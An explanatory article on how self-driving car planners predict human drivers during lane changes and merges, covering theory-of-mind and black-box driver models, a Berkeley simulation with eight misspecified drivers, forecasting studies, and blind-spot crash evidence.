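# How self-driving cars misjudge human drivers when merging and changing lanes

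## How a self-driving car predicts other drivers when it changes lanes

The software that drives a self-driving car has to predict where nearby drivers will be in a few seconds, because a path that is clear now may not be clear when the car gets there. Changing lanes makes this harder. A car that merges in front of someone in dense traffic often needs that person to slow down a little, so the safety of the merge depends on a driver the software does not control.

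The car's software includes a driver model, which predicts what a nearby human driver will do, and a planner, which uses those predictions to choose the car's own path and speed. When a prediction is wrong, the planner may choose a manoeuvre that would have been safe if the driver had behaved as predicted but is dangerous given what the driver actually does. The reasons are often ordinary: the driver cannot see the car, brakes far harder than necessary, or speeds up to stay in front. The claim that such errors add danger rests partly on engineering arguments and partly on measurements from simulators, crash reports and traffic data.

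### Plan, take one step, plan again

Sensors supply the positions, speeds and headings of nearby vehicles, and the driver model uses these to forecast the next few seconds. The planner scores possible paths against that forecast. Progress raises a path's score, and a collision lowers it steeply. The car carries out only the first step of the best path, then measures the traffic again and repeats the process. Engineers call this loop model predictive control. The planning horizon is how far into the future the planner evaluates paths before choosing one.

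Self-driving cars plan only a short time ahead because the number of possible futures grows so fast. In *Collaborative Planning for Mixed-Autonomy Lane Merging*, Bansal, Cosgun and colleagues (2018) simulated a self-driving car and a human-driven car that had to swap lanes before the road ran out. Each car had five possible actions (speed up, slow down, hold speed, move left, move right), so there were 25 combinations at every step. A complete search of the next 6 seconds in 0.2-second steps would cover 25³⁰ sequences. Bansal and colleagues used one-second steps instead, which reduced the number to 25⁶, or about 244 million. With pruning, the search usually finished within 0.2 seconds.

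A planner that plans only a short time ahead can misjudge a merge, because the reward for getting ahead of another driver may come after the period it considers. In *Hierarchical Game-Theoretic Planning for Autonomous Vehicles*, Fisac, Bronstein and colleagues (2018) worked around this by adding a coarse model of the longer-term game between the two drivers. This model assigns a value to each situation, and the detailed short-term planner uses that value to account for what may happen later.

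### What goes into a driver model

The simplest driver model assumes that the human will keep driving at the same speed. More elaborate models learn from data how people drive, or treat the car and the human as a team with one shared goal, or as players in a game with different goals. *Courteous Autonomous Cars* (Sun, Zhan and colleagues, 2018) lists all of these among the approaches researchers had tried by then.

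A theory-of-mind model assumes that the human picks actions to maximise a reward. The name comes from psychology, where theory of mind is the ability to understand what other people want and intend. The reward is a single number, a weighted sum of things that drivers plausibly care about:

> reward = w₁ × progress − w₂ × closeness to other cars − w₃ × distance from the lane centre − …

Engineers choose the items on the list by hand and learn the weights from recordings of people driving. They use inverse reinforcement learning, which searches for the weights that make the recorded choices the best available, or nearly so. A driver who keeps well clear of other cars gets a large w₂.

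A black-box model makes no assumption about goals. It is usually a neural network that engineers fit to recorded behaviour, and it forecasts the human's next movements from the recent movements of both cars. Such a model can in principle capture habits that no engineer thought to put in a reward, but it has little basis for a forecast in situations that the recordings do not contain. A theory-of-mind model can cover more situations with less data, because an assumption such as "people avoid collisions" also applies to merges that nobody has recorded. This is an advantage only if the assumption holds for the driver in question.

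### Counting on the other driver's response

A constant-speed model treats a human-driven car as a moving obstacle whose course won't change whatever the self-driving car does, so the only sensible plan is to keep out of its way. In *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions*, Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016) at the University of California, Berkeley, described this approach as defensive and opaque. They argued that it ignores how drivers respond to the self-driving car. A car that edges into a lane causes the driver behind to slow down, and a planner could take that into account. Their conference poster compares two lane changes. The car hangs back and merges behind the human when it treats the human as a moving obstacle, but merges ahead when its model includes the human's response. Sadigh and colleagues note that the second plan relies on the human to brake.

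The complaint about the older planners was that they wait too long, not that they crash. *Planning for cars that coordinate with people* (Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues, 2018), a longer version of the same work, calls the moving-obstacle approach "physically safe". The new method is more efficient because it relies on the other driver.

It does so through two linked optimisations. Let *c* be the car's plan, meaning its steering and acceleration over the horizon, and let *h* be the human's plan. Let *x* stand for the present positions and speeds of both cars, *H* for the human's total reward over the horizon and *C* for the car's. The driver model forecasts the plan that is best for the human, given the car's plan:

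> ĥ(c) = the h that maximises H(x, c, h)

The planner then picks the plan that is best for the car, given that the human will answer in that way:

> ĉ = the c that maximises C(x, c, ĥ(c))

Before the car's planner can score a candidate plan, it must compute the human driver's best response to that plan. Economists call this a leader-follower, or Stackelberg, game, in which the leader (here, the car) commits to a move and the follower (the human driver) chooses the best response.

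In a fuller model, each driver would reason about the other's reasoning. In *Safe and Interactive Autonomy*, the dissertation that describes the method at length, Sadigh (2017) gives three reasons for using a simpler model. The full game takes far too long to solve when steering and speed can take any value. It may also have several equilibria, with no rule for choosing among them. Finally, people do not solve such games when they drive.

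The mathematics also shows why some planners never try to merge ahead. To improve a plan, the planner computes how its score changes when the plan changes slightly:

> dC/dc = ∂C/∂c + (∂C/∂h) × (dĥ/dc)

The first term is the direct effect, such as the progress that the car gains by accelerating. The second is the indirect effect through the other driver, which is how much the human's plan shifts multiplied by how much that shift benefits the car. Under a constant-speed model, dĥ/dc is zero, so the second term drops out and no small adjustment to the car's plan can gain anything by getting the human to yield. Black-box models can also predict almost no response to the car. In *On the Utility of Model Learning in HRI* (human-robot interaction), Swamy, Schulz and colleagues (2019) first trained a neural network on a human driving alone. The network's forecasts hardly changed with the car's plan,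 and the planner let the human pass and merged behind.

For a theory-of-mind model, dĥ/dc follows from the assumption that the human has already found the best plan. At a maximum the slope of *H* with respect to *h* is zero. Differentiating that condition with respect to *c* gives

> dĥ/dc = −(∂²H/∂h²)⁻¹ × (∂²H/∂h∂c)

The predicted response is large when the car's move changes the human driver's incentives a lot, and small when the driver strongly prefers one plan. Its size therefore depends on the reward the engineers wrote. If that reward penalizes being close to other cars, the formula will predict that the driver makes room, whether or not the actual driver is looking.

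### What the driver has to know and do

For ĥ(c) to be a good forecast, the human driver has to see the car and know *c*, the car's plan for the next few seconds, which exists only inside the software. The driver also has to respond with the plan that scores best under weights learned from other people's driving.

Sadigh defends the assumption that a human driver knows the self-driving car's plan by arguing that, over such a short horizon, the driver can extrapolate what the car is doing. Swamy and colleagues, whose group overlaps with the one that proposed the method, more bluntly compare this to reading the robot's mind. Sadigh also concedes in the dissertation that the model, which assumes a cooperative best response, would not work well in adversarial situations, and that some drivers are aggressive enough never to brake for a merging car.

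Some of these failures occur because the model uses the wrong weights. A driver who tolerates small distances has a smaller w₂, the weight on collision avoidance, than the model uses, and more data on that driver would fix the forecast. Other failures occur because the model is misspecified, meaning that its built-in assumptions do not fit the real driver, whatever values its parameters take. For example, a driver might fail to brake because they have not seen the car. Sadigh imitated distracted drivers by lowering w₂, which produces a simulated human who fails to brake but is also careless about a lorry in plain view. No value of w₂ describes the real driver, who is careful about everything they see. Swamy and colleagues expect theory-of-mind models to be misspecified in general, and they tested the effects in simulation with eight kinds of human who break the models' assumptions.

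The early evidence that people respond as the model predicts comes from a study Sadigh reports, in which ten licensed drivers used a driving simulator with a steering wheel and pedals. In one scenario, the car's reward included a bonus for slowing the human down. The car moved in front of people, and they drove significantly slower than in the control runs (p < 0.0001). In other scenarios, it straddled two lanes, which pushed people to one side, or backed up slightly at an intersection, which got them to go first. The participants' speeds changed in the predicted direction but did not match those of the model's ideal human.

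The study measured the car's influence on drivers, but not whether merging ahead of them was more or less dangerous than merging behind. Ten people concentrating on a simulator also do not represent the drivers who matter most here, those who fail to notice the car or who resent it. Sadigh says the method would need a stronger emphasis on safety, a longer planning horizon and better models of how drivers differ before it could be used on a road.

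Bansal and colleagues also argued that the nested form makes the car selfish unless someone writes consideration for the human into its reward. The reward covers the car's own goals, and the human's wishes are used only to predict what the human will do. They instead had the planner maximise a mixture, α × (car's reward) + (1 − α) × (human's reward), and recruited 21 people to drive against it using a keyboard and a view from above. Over 325 recorded trials, the people reached their lane significantly sooner when α was 0.6 than when the car was fully selfish at α = 1. This finding is again about delay rather than crashes, but it shows that a merge that suits the car can leave the other driver worse off even when nobody comes close to a collision.

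Later versions of the Berkeley planner depend less on a cooperative driver. *Influencing Interactions Between Human Drivers and Autonomous Vehicles* (Sadigh, 2020) describes a car that does not merge ahead of a driver who appears distracted. It also describes some planners that check whether a driver is paying attention by moving slightly towards the lane to see if the driver reacts.

### One lane change and four drivers

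A worked example, using illustrative values rather than measurements, shows how much a lane change can depend on predicting the other driver correctly. A self-driving car travelling at 25 m/s (90 km/h) starts a lane change that takes 4 seconds. In the new lane, a human driver is approaching from behind at 28 m/s. The gap, measured bumper to bumper along the lane, is 15 m at the start and is shrinking at 3 m/s. The time to collision, which is the gap divided by the closing speed, is therefore 5 seconds. This measure applies only while the gap is shrinking. The self-driving car holds its speed throughout, so how the gap changes depends on what the human driver does.

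| What the human does | Gap at 1 s | 2 s | 3 s | 4 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brakes at 1.5 m/s² after 1 s, until the speeds match | 12 m | 9.8 m | 9 m | 9 m |
| Does not notice the car | 12 m | 9 m | 6 m | 3 m |
| Accelerates at 1 m/s² to stay ahead | 11.5 m | 7 m | 1.5 m | none |
| Brakes at 5 m/s² for 3 s | 14.5 m | 19 m | 28.5 m | 40.5 m |

A theory-of-mind model would typically predict that the driver will brake gently. The closing speed then falls to zero over 2 seconds, and the gap never drops below 9 m, which is tight at this speed but stable. A planner using this prediction will change lanes.

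If the human does not notice, the lane change ends with 3 m between the bumpers and 1 second left to avoid a collision.

When the human driver accelerates, the gap is gone after about 3.2 seconds. By then the human is closing at more than 6 m/s, and the self-driving car is most of the way into the lane. The driver saw the car, and the forecast failed because it was based on a wrong assumption about what the driver wanted.

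Repeated replanning catches such errors to some extent, but the evidence comes late. After one second, the gap is 12 m whether the other driver is about to brake or has noticed nothing, and it differs by only half a metre if the driver is speeding up. Suppose that the software detects the problem after 2 seconds and accelerates at 1.5 m/s². If the other driver has noticed nothing, this is enough to match speeds by the end of the manoeuvre, with 6 m remaining. If the other driver is speeding up to stay ahead, the same acceleration delays contact by only about 0.3 seconds, and the self-driving car would have to brake or steer back to its old lane.

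The driver who brakes hard can be hit from behind, despite looking like the safest of the four because the gap to the self-driving car dips to about 14 m and then opens quickly. Suppose another car is 20 m behind the human, also doing 28 m/s, and its driver reacts after 1.5 seconds and then brakes just as hard. The human sheds 15 m/s in 3 seconds of braking. The follower slows by the same amount 1.5 seconds later, so it would need 1.5 × 15 = 22.5 m to avoid a collision, more than the 20 m available. It hits the human's car about 3.5 seconds after the braking began, at a closing speed of 5 m/s. Behind the gentle driver, who would have slowed by 3 m/s, the follower would have lost only 4.5 m of the gap.

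The self-driving car is well clear when this happens. Its sensors may record a lane change with an ample gap, and the manoeuvre would count as a success in a tally of the car's own collisions. A claim that a wrong prediction made a merge riskier is therefore incomplete unless it specifies who faced the risk. An inattentive driver endangers the people in both cars. A driver who is more cautious than predicted can lower the risk for the self-driving car but raise it for someone further back, whom the planner may not have considered. According to the dissertation, the method's biggest limitation is its focus on a single human driver.

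### The price of expecting the worst

The planner could always assume the least helpful driver. In the example, a human who accelerates at 1 m/s² for the whole 4 seconds gains 20 m on the self-driving car, so the planner would need a gap of more than 20 m behind the car to rule out contact during the manoeuvre. If everyone in the target lane keeps a 20 m gap, as the follower did, a car 5 m long would have at most 15 m behind it, even with no room to spare in front. The planner would reject every such gap, and the car would never merge while traffic stayed this dense.

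Waiting can also cause problems, often for other people. *StylePredict* (Chandra, Bera and Manocha, 2020) describes a Tesla on Autopilot, a driver-assistance system that a human supervises, which slowed down to wait for an excessively large gap in the next lane and blocked the traffic behind it. The paper presents this as an observed case of a conservative system frustrating the drivers around it. The case doesn't show how often this happens or whether crashes follow.

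Where a lane ends, waiting can also make the merge harder. A car that has stopped at the end of a slip road and then accelerates at 2.5 m/s² needs about 11 seconds to reach 28 m/s. In that time, a human driver holding 28 m/s gains nearly 160 m on it. If the planner rejected a 15 m gap at motorway speed, the car now needs one ten times as long, unless a driver brakes for it.

A planner can weigh several possible responses by their probability, which is a middle course between relying on the most likely forecast and planning for the worst one. Sadigh names this as a next step, and the method of Fisac and colleagues allows for human decisions that are not fully predictable. In an invented example, 99 drivers in 100 brake gently and one accelerates. A planner that uses only the most likely response will merge every time, and will merge in front of the accelerating driver once in a hundred merges.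 A planner that weighs both responses may require a larger gap, depending on how heavily its score counts a collision. But the probabilities come from a driver model, and if that model leaves out drivers who speed up on purpose, the planner will give them a weight of zero.

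## The Berkeley simulation: one planner and eight kinds of unexpected driver

It is hard to study how a planner responds to drivers its model doesn't account for on real roads, because bad merges would put people at risk. Swamy and colleagues used a simulation, in which they programmed both the human and the car. They began with a human who behaves exactly as the theory-of-mind model assumes, then changed that human in one respect after another and measured the planner's reward.

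The study has two versions with different conclusions. Rohan Choudhury, Gokul Swamy and colleagues published the first in March 2019, with Choudhury and Swamy as joint first authors. It has seven altered drivers, and the self-driving car starts behind the human in the same lane. The revision adds Schulz as an author, replaces that scene with a merge, and includes an eighth driver who wants to stay ahead of the car. Both versions use mostly the same drivers, so the differences in their conclusions show how much the results depend on the traffic scene.

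### The merge and the training data

The revised scene is a three-lane road. Trucks block the centre and right lanes, so only the left lane is open. A human driver is behind the self-driving car or to its left. The car's reward is higher for merging in front of that driver than for waiting for them to pass.

The researchers compared three ways of learning to do this. Two pair a planner with a driver model, either a theory-of-mind model or a black-box model. The third, model-free reinforcement learning, has neither a driver model nor a planner and learns by trial and error which controls earn reward.

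The researchers tried several neural networks for the black-box model, all trained first on recordings of a human driving alone. They then trained one on recordings of the self-driving car holding a constant speed near the human, which they also used to train the theory-of-mind model. With another, they had the car drive using the current network, retrained the network on what happened, and repeated the cycle. They trained a third on data that nobody could collect on a real road, because it came from a car that had access to the human's future response and used it to plan the best merge.

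When the human behaved as assumed, the theory-of-mind planner merged ahead from the start, because its forecasts changed with the car's plan, while the networks' forecasts barely did. Neither constant-speed recordings nor data the car collected itself fixed this. If the network predicts that the human will not make room, the car never tries to merge ahead, so it collects no examples of a human making room that could correct the prediction.

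Only the network with the privileged data caught up, and it needed about ten times as many samples. (This seems inconsistent with a figure caption in the revision, according to which the car using that network waits, on average, for the human to pass.) Model-free learning needed several orders of magnitude more data and still did not catch up.

In the first version, Swamy and colleagues found that the self-collecting network did almost match the theory-of-mind planner, but it needed about a hundred times as much data. The scene probably explains the difference, because a car stuck behind the human, with a progress weight ten times the human's, will provoke reactions whether or not its network predicts them. Swamy and colleagues also warn that gathering such data around people could be prohibitively expensive or dangerous, since the car has to interact with them while its model is still bad.

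### Eight drivers who break the assumptions

| Driver | What the researchers changed | The habit it stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Obstructed view | The human cannot see cars outside a double cone with a vertex angle of 45° | Blind spots |
| Lane prediction | The human swerves out of a lane if the self-driving car angles slightly towards it | More caution than necessary |
| Myopic | The human plans only one step ahead | Little foresight |
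| Non-isotropic distance | The penalty for closeness reaches further along the road than across it | Uneven comfort with nearby cars |
| Bounded controls | The limits on acceleration and turning are half as high | Gentle drivers and weaker cars |
| Blindspot-protective | The human pays an extra penalty when a car is in their blind spot | Unease about cars they can't see |
| Panicking | Bounded controls, plus an immediate stop when a car is less than two car lengths behind | A nervous beginner |
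| Aggressive | The collision-avoidance term changes sign, and its centre moves to a point in front of the self-driving car | Wanting to stay ahead |

The original theory-of-mind model is misspecified for all eight.

Swamy and colleagues built the obstructed-view driver because, they argue, a car that ignores blind spots will take riskier manoeuvres, expecting people to see it when they can't. The test itself measures reward, and the geometry suggests that this driver's obstructed view matters in few merges.

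A cone with a vertex angle of 45° extends 22.5° to either side of its axis. Suppose that one cone points forward and the other back, that lanes are 3.5 m wide, and that cars are 5 m long. The driver then sees a car in the next lane once its centre is 3.5 / tan 22.5° ≈ 8.5 m ahead of or behind the centre of the driver's own car, which leaves a gap of about 3.5 m between the two cars. This driver would miss only a car that is nearly alongside, and would have seen the self-driving car from the beginning of the worked lane change with a 15 m gap.

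The rewards in the first version are consistent with this. Both kinds of driver model did almost as well with the obstructed-view driver as with the unaltered one, and Swamy and colleagues explain that a car overtaking from behind is rarely in this driver's blind spot. The blind spot is more likely to matter in the revised merge, but the rewards don't measure how close the cars came.

The researchers predict that the car will lose influence over the overcautious lane-prediction driver, because a car that doesn't know how easily this person moves over may not fully exploit it. They don't claim that this is dangerous, and the simulation gives no grounds for saying so. In the first version, the change had no effect because both cars start in the same lane. In the revision, this driver behaved so much like the original that both kinds of model kept their usual reward.

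The scene could not have shown harm to anyone beside or behind an overcautious driver, because the only other vehicles in it are the self-driving car and the trucks.

The two versions differ most with the panicking driver. When the self-driving car starts behind, this driver stops dead in front of it. Swamy and colleagues write that the theory-of-mind car barely skirts the stopped car, and add in a caption that it could not avoid that car completely. The car with the black-box model changed lanes and passed at full speed.

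In the revision, the same nervousness helps the theory-of-mind planner. The nervous human is slow, so merging in front is easy, and the planner earns even more reward than it does with the unaltered human. The myopic and bounded-controls drivers are slow too, with the same effect. Not expecting a driver to stop is dangerous for a car following that driver, but it may be harmless for a car trying to get in front, at least as long as nobody is following the human.

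With the myopic driver in the first version, who plans one step ahead, both methods initially drove the car straight into the human's. After 250 samples, the theory-of-mind planner had learned to change lanes, while the car with the black-box model still hit the human's car. The black-box model began to outperform the theory-of-mind planner at about 500 samples. By 2,500, its car had learned to change lanes only partly and force the human out of their shared lane, which earned a higher reward, though few people would consider it the safer way to pass.

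Both methods scored lower in the first version when the human driver had bounded controls, because the human could not get out of the way quickly and the self-driving car spent more time close by. This is the closest the study comes to describing exposure to a collision, and it gives no figure. The blindspot-protective driver, who may speed up or slow down to keep cars out of the blind spot, made little difference in either version.

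The non-isotropic driver has a penalty that reaches further along the road than across it. Swamy and colleagues first justified this by saying that people are more comfortable with a car behind them than beside them. In the revision, they said instead that some people would rather have a car beside them than in their own lane. Only the second reason fits the penalty. In the first version of the paper, the black-box model began to outperform the theory-of-mind model after 900 samples with this driver.

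The first version concludes from results like these that black-box models eventually perform better if they get enough interaction data. In the revised merge, they caught up for most of the altered drivers but never performed better.

### The aggressive driver

The researchers added the eighth driver to create dangerous situations for a car that relies on the theory-of-mind assumptions. They reasoned that people may distrust a new self-driving car, expect it to brake for no reason, and prefer to be in front of it. Other evidence addresses whether real drivers do this.

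An ordinary simulated human loses reward for being close to the self-driving car. As the researchers describe it, the aggressive version replaces that penalty with a reward for being at a spot just in front of the car, so nothing in the reward makes the human avoid this particular car. A real driver who races a merging car presumably still wants to avoid hitting it, so this simulated driver is a harsher test than most competitive people would be.

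The planner with the theory-of-mind model got a higher reward than the one with the black-box model, even though its model of this kind of driver was wrong. Giving the black-box model more data did not raise its planner's reward. The theory-of-mind model predicted that the human would slow down more than they did, so its planner rated merging in front as the best option and merged aggressively, which increased its reward over the whole run.

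The short planning horizon explains this. In an example with invented numbers, merging in front gains 1 point of progress per step compared with waiting, and the run lasts 20 steps, but the planner looks only 5 steps ahead. All the penalties for closeness come in those first 5 steps. They would total 2 points if the human yielded, but this human does not yield much, so they total 8.

- With an accurate forecast, the planner sees 5 − 8 = −3 and waits.
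- With the wrong forecast, it sees 5 − 2 = +3 and merges.
- Over the full run, the merge is worth 20 − 8 = +12.

The accurate forecast leads to the worse result because the benefits of merging come after the end of the planning horizon. The wrong forecast leaves out some of the drawbacks, which happens to offset the missing benefits. A planner that looked 20 steps ahead would have merged even when given the accurate forecast, so the wrong forecast helps only because the horizon is too short.

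The planner also doesn't adjust to the danger. If the real penalties were 25 points, the merge would lose 5 points overall, but the planner would still calculate a gain of 3 and merge. The researchers call the merge the right long-term decision "at least according to the reward function we specified".

### Why a rewarded merge can still be risky

Reward is the only outcome the researchers measured. Neither version reports a collision rate, a smallest gap or a time to collision. Some descriptions of individual runs mention crashes, but the researchers did not count them.

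The reward does contain a penalty for closeness, so it might seem to cover safety already. Swamy and colleagues give the human's penalty in the first version as a bell curve, and they say that the self-driving car's reward is similar. If *d* is the distance between the centres of the two cars, σ the width of the curve and *w* its weight, the penalty at each step is

> penalty = w × exp(−d² / 2σ²)

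The penalty is about 1% of its maximum at a distance of 3σ, 14% at 2σ and 61% at 1σ, and it reaches 100% only when the centres coincide. The curve stays smooth at the distance where the two bodies touch. The penalty for a collision is finite, so enough progress can outweigh it, especially when progress carries ten times its usual weight.

The curve also penalises a given distance between two cars' centres equally in every direction. It gives the same penalty to two cars driving normally side by side in 3.5 m lanes as to two 5 m cars in the same lane when one has driven 1.5 m into the other, because the centres are 3.5 m apart in both cases. Other parts of the reward may differ between these situations, but a total that includes this term cannot be used as a count of crashes.

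The way the aggressive merge went suggests that it was riskier than waiting, which would have avoided the contest. The car moved in front of a driver who was trying to be in front of it and who slowed less than the planner had predicted, so the space behind the car was probably smaller than planned. The extra risk would fall on the people in both cars, including a human driver whose interests don't figure in the car's reward. The study doesn't measure how much risk was added, and a simulation in which the other driver has no reason to avoid the car could not produce a realistic figure.

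### Old models, new drivers

In the last experiment, the researchers took models trained on the unaltered human driver and tested them on the altered drivers without retraining. This resembles ordinary driving more than the other tests do, because a car on the road encounters strangers but relies on a model it learned from other people.

In the first version, Swamy and colleagues found that the theory-of-mind model was ahead with all seven drivers, even those for whom a retrained network would have beaten it easily. The reward axis of their chart runs from 20,500 to 21,000, and those points cannot be converted into metres or crashes.

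The theory-of-mind model tended to transfer better in the revision too. With the slow drivers, it correctly kept predicting that a merge in front would work. The black-box model predicted badly because the situations no longer resembled its training data. The theory-of-mind model also got more reward with the aggressive and obstructed-view drivers. This favours theory of mind for a company choosing a driver model, but the ranking is by reward and could change if the same runs were ranked by smallest gap.

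The researchers present these results as a few data points about hypothetical humans, from one task and one kind of theory-of-mind model. They expect black-box models to perform better in general once they have enough of the right data. They also warn that a wrong theory-of-mind model and a short horizon could combine particularly badly in another setting, where the two errors add up instead of cancelling. They note that if a car starts behind the human and accelerates until the human moves out of the way, random predictions work as well as accurate ones.

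### Accurate forecasts in other simulators

Other researchers have since found, using recorded traffic, that better predictions need not give better plans, so the claim no longer depends on one toy merge. *What Truly Matters in Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving?* (2023) reports a substantial disparity, for two different planners, between how accurate a forecasting model is on recordings and how well a car drives with it.

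Later work adds collisions, which the Berkeley study lacks. *Closing the Loop* (Bouzidi, Schlauch and colleagues, 2025) uses 50 interactive scenes from recordings of real traffic, including lane changes, merges and pedestrian crossings. A simulated car drove through each scene for 15 seconds with various forecasting models and two planners. One planner used only the most likely forecast for each road user. The other kept separate plans ready for several possible futures and delayed choosing between them. For comparison, the researchers also supplied perfect forecasts taken from the recordings.

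| Source of the forecasts | Average forecast error | Collisions, planning for one future | Collisions, planning for several |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect forecasts | 0 m | 12% | 2% |
| Wayformer | 0.87 m | 14% | 6% |
| MTR | 0.94 m | 12% | 8% |
| MTR-Mini | 0.98 m | 16% | 2% |
| Simple kinematics | 1.5 to 2.9 m | 18% | 4% |

Wayformer and MTR are neural networks, and MTR-Mini is a version of MTR with 86% fewer parameters. The error is measured on the best of up to six forecasts per road user. Each scene is 2% of the total, so the results within a column differ by at most three scenes, which is too few to rank the forecasting models.

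The difference between the columns is harder to dismiss. Even with perfect forecasts, the car that planned for one future collided in six scenes, while the car that planned for several collided in one. Planning for several futures cannot explain the whole gap, because a perfect forecast contains only one. The second car also drove more slowly, at 8.6 m/s against 9.2 m/s, and its planner may simply be better at keeping clear of other vehicles.

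The other road users in these scenes repeat their recorded movements and never react to the simulated car, so each resembles the driver who has not noticed it. The test can show how well a planner uses a forecast, but not what happens when its plan depends on another driver braking and that driver speeds up instead.

Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2025), in *Perfect Prediction or Plenty of Proposals?*, ran a test in which other cars do react. They took four planners that combine forecasting with planning and replaced their forecasts with perfect ones. The overall scores of all four fell on 80 difficult scenes, which include lane changes in dense traffic. DTPP, which forecasts how others would respond to each candidate path, dropped from 37.3 to 25.1 out of 100, although its scores for collisions and time to collision improved.

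In the Berkeley merge, a wrong forecast raised the reward, but the study didn't measure safety. With DTPP, an accurate forecast made the car safer but lowered its overall score, because the score also counts things like progress and comfort. Anyone who saw only the totals would misjudge the risk in the DTPP result, and might well misjudge it in the Berkeley one.

Accurate forecasts do not always make the car safer, though. Another of the four planners did worse on the collision measures when it had perfect forecasts. Distelzweig and colleagues also show DTPP crossing an intersection while a pedestrian is on the road. Its path ends in a collision when it has perfect forecasts, but it avoids the pedestrian when it uses its own inaccurate ones. Forecasts were still useful overall. In the simulations where the planner controlled the car, every planner scored lower without any forecasts than with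 its own.

Developers can also use a driver model before the car is on the road, to simulate other drivers while the car's software learns. In *Behavioural Quality Is Not Learning Utility*, Jiang, Kulic and colleagues (2026) trained motorway driving policies against eight different models of human drivers, then tested each policy against all eight. One of the eight is the Intelligent Driver Model, a standard formula for how people follow the car in front. When tested against this model, the policy trained with it earned an average reward of 26.9, and five policies trained with other models earned more.

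Three of those five had trained among neural-network drivers with crash rates between 45% and 63%, far higher than those of real motorists. Policies that had trained among drivers who accelerated and steered at random did poorly, so difficulty alone does not explain the benefit. Jiang and colleagues suspect that a policy becomes more robust when the other drivers are troublesome but still behave in an orderly way. A model that crashes that often would poorly predict what the person in the next lane is about to do, so the best driver model for training a car may not be the one the car should use on the road.

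## Drivers who cannot see the car: experiments on field of view

Roof pillars block part of a driver's direct view, and the mirrors cover only some of what lies behind. The area on each side that the driver still cannot see is the blind spot. A vehicle that overtakes quickly crosses it in a second or two, but one travelling at the same speed as the driver can stay in it. In *Examination of Lane Change Crashes and Potential IVHS Countermeasures*, a report for the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), Chovan, Tijerina and Alexander (1994) describe an ideal driver who checks the mirrors and then the blind spot, perhaps changing speed a little to bring a hidden vehicle into view.

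### What drivers miss

Most drivers who crash while changing lanes seem not to have seen the other vehicle. Chovan and colleagues reviewed two small samples of US lane-change crashes, one of 16 detailed investigations and one of 144 police reports. In about 94% of cases in the first sample, the driver changing lanes did not see the other vehicle before the impact. In the second the figure was 64%, but only 31 of the reports had enough detail to tell. The first sample overrepresents severe crashes, and both date from the early 1990s.

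Many of the unseen vehicles were not in a blind spot, and Chovan and colleagues could not establish why the drivers had missed them. Some drivers may not have looked. Lee, Olsen and Wierwille (2004), in *A Comprehensive Examination of Naturalistic Lane-Changes*, recorded 16 commuters making 8,667 lane changes and studied 500 closely, mainly the more urgent or crowded ones. In the three seconds before moving left, drivers checked the left mirror about half the time. Before moving right, they checked the right mirror about a fifth of the time, although they used the central mirror more often. They signalled in only 44% of the lane changes.

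These figures describe drivers who change lanes, so they apply most directly when a human moves into a self-driving car's lane. When the self-driving car merges, the driver already in the target lane has to notice it, and there is less evidence about those drivers. Of 13 such drivers in the detailed investigations, 8 made no attempt to avoid the crash. Chovan and colleagues take this as a sign that drivers were often unaware of the other vehicle, though some may have seen it too late to react.

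The measured benefit of blind spot warning lights is modest, even if unseen vehicles cause most lane-change crashes. *Effects of blind spot monitoring systems on police-reported lane-change crashes* compares US crash rates from 2009 to 2015 for the same vehicle models with and without the optional system. Cars that had it were in 14% fewer lane-change crashes (95% confidence interval 2% to 24%). At that rate, equipping every US vehicle would have prevented about 50,000 crashes in 2015. A warning can't help a driver who ignores it, and a sensor aimed only at the blind spot will miss vehicles approaching from further back.

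Newer data on these warnings are scarce, although MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, reports that more than half of new US vehicles have them. MITRE's *PARTS partnering to advance traffic safety* (2025) describes a study that linked 98 million vehicles to 21.2 million crashes, but the study covered five other driver-assistance features, such as automatic emergency braking and lane keeping.

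More recent work on visibility has focused on the view ahead. According to the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), the area that drivers of three popular SUVs could see within 10 metres shrank by as much as 58% over successive redesigns between 1997 and 2023. Streetsblog USA's *America's Blind Spots Are Expanding* (2025) reports that the largest change was in the Honda CR-V, whose drivers could see 68% of that area in the 1997 model and 28% in the 2022 model.

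Hu and Cicchino (2026), in *Effects of driver direct visibility in passenger vehicles*, compared measurements of vehicles' blind zones with records of drivers hitting pedestrians while turning. Compared with vehicles that had small blind zones on the driver's side, those with large ones had a 70% higher risk of hitting a pedestrian in a left turn, and those with medium-sized ones had a 59% higher risk, according to Claims Journal (2025). This is good evidence that a vehicle's shape affects what its driver hits, but it is weak evidence about merging, because a car is much larger than a pedestrian and usually arrives from the side or from behind.

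### A planner that assumes it has been seen

A self-driving car can usually detect a human-driven car even when that car's driver cannot see the self-driving car. It is a mistake to model the driver as having the same information, as the theory-of-mind model does.

Accounting for a driver's limited view can change whether a self-driving car should merge. Suppose, using invented numbers, that merging ahead of a driver saves 4 seconds and that the planner treats a crash as equivalent to 10,000 seconds of delay. The merge is worthwhile only if the probability of a crash is below 4 / 10,000 = 0.0004. If the driver fails to notice the car 1 time in 100, and 1 in 10 of those failures ends in a crash, the probability of a crash is 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001. The expected delay from a crash is then 10 seconds, which is more than the 4 seconds saved, so the car should wait. A planner whose driver model assumes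 full vision would merge, because it treats the probability that the driver fails to notice the car as zero.

An estimate of 1 crash per 1,000 is far too high for ordinary lane changes. At that rate, Lee and colleagues' commuters would have had about nine crashes, and they had none. But over 90% of their lane changes were not urgent and did not leave little room for anyone in the next lane. A merge that works only if another driver brakes leaves less margin for error if that driver fails to notice the merging car.

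The average also leaves out a difference that the planner could use. Suppose that in 90 of every 100 merges, the driver can easily see the car at the start and misses it in 1 of every 1,000 such merges. In the other 10, the car starts in the driver's blind spot, and the driver misses it in 91 of every 1,000 such merges. The overall rate is still 1 in 100.

| Policy over 100 opportunities | Time saved | Expected cost of crashes | Net |
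|---|---|---|---|
| Always merge | 400 s | 1,000 s | −600 s |
| Always wait | 0 s | 0 s | 0 s |
| Merge only when easily visible | 360 s | 90 s | +270 s |

A planner given only the average should wait every time. One that is also given the driver's field of view should take 90 of the 100 merges, which avoids nine-tenths of the expected crashes. If planners were always required to allow for the driver not seeing the car, they would not have to estimate these probabilities, but they would miss some merges.

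These totals depend on how the planner values a crash. If it treats a crash as equivalent to losing only 2,000 seconds, the break-even probability rises to 0.002, and merging every time would save 200 seconds overall. The value also has to include harm to the other driver, who did not choose the risk and gains nothing from the 4 seconds.

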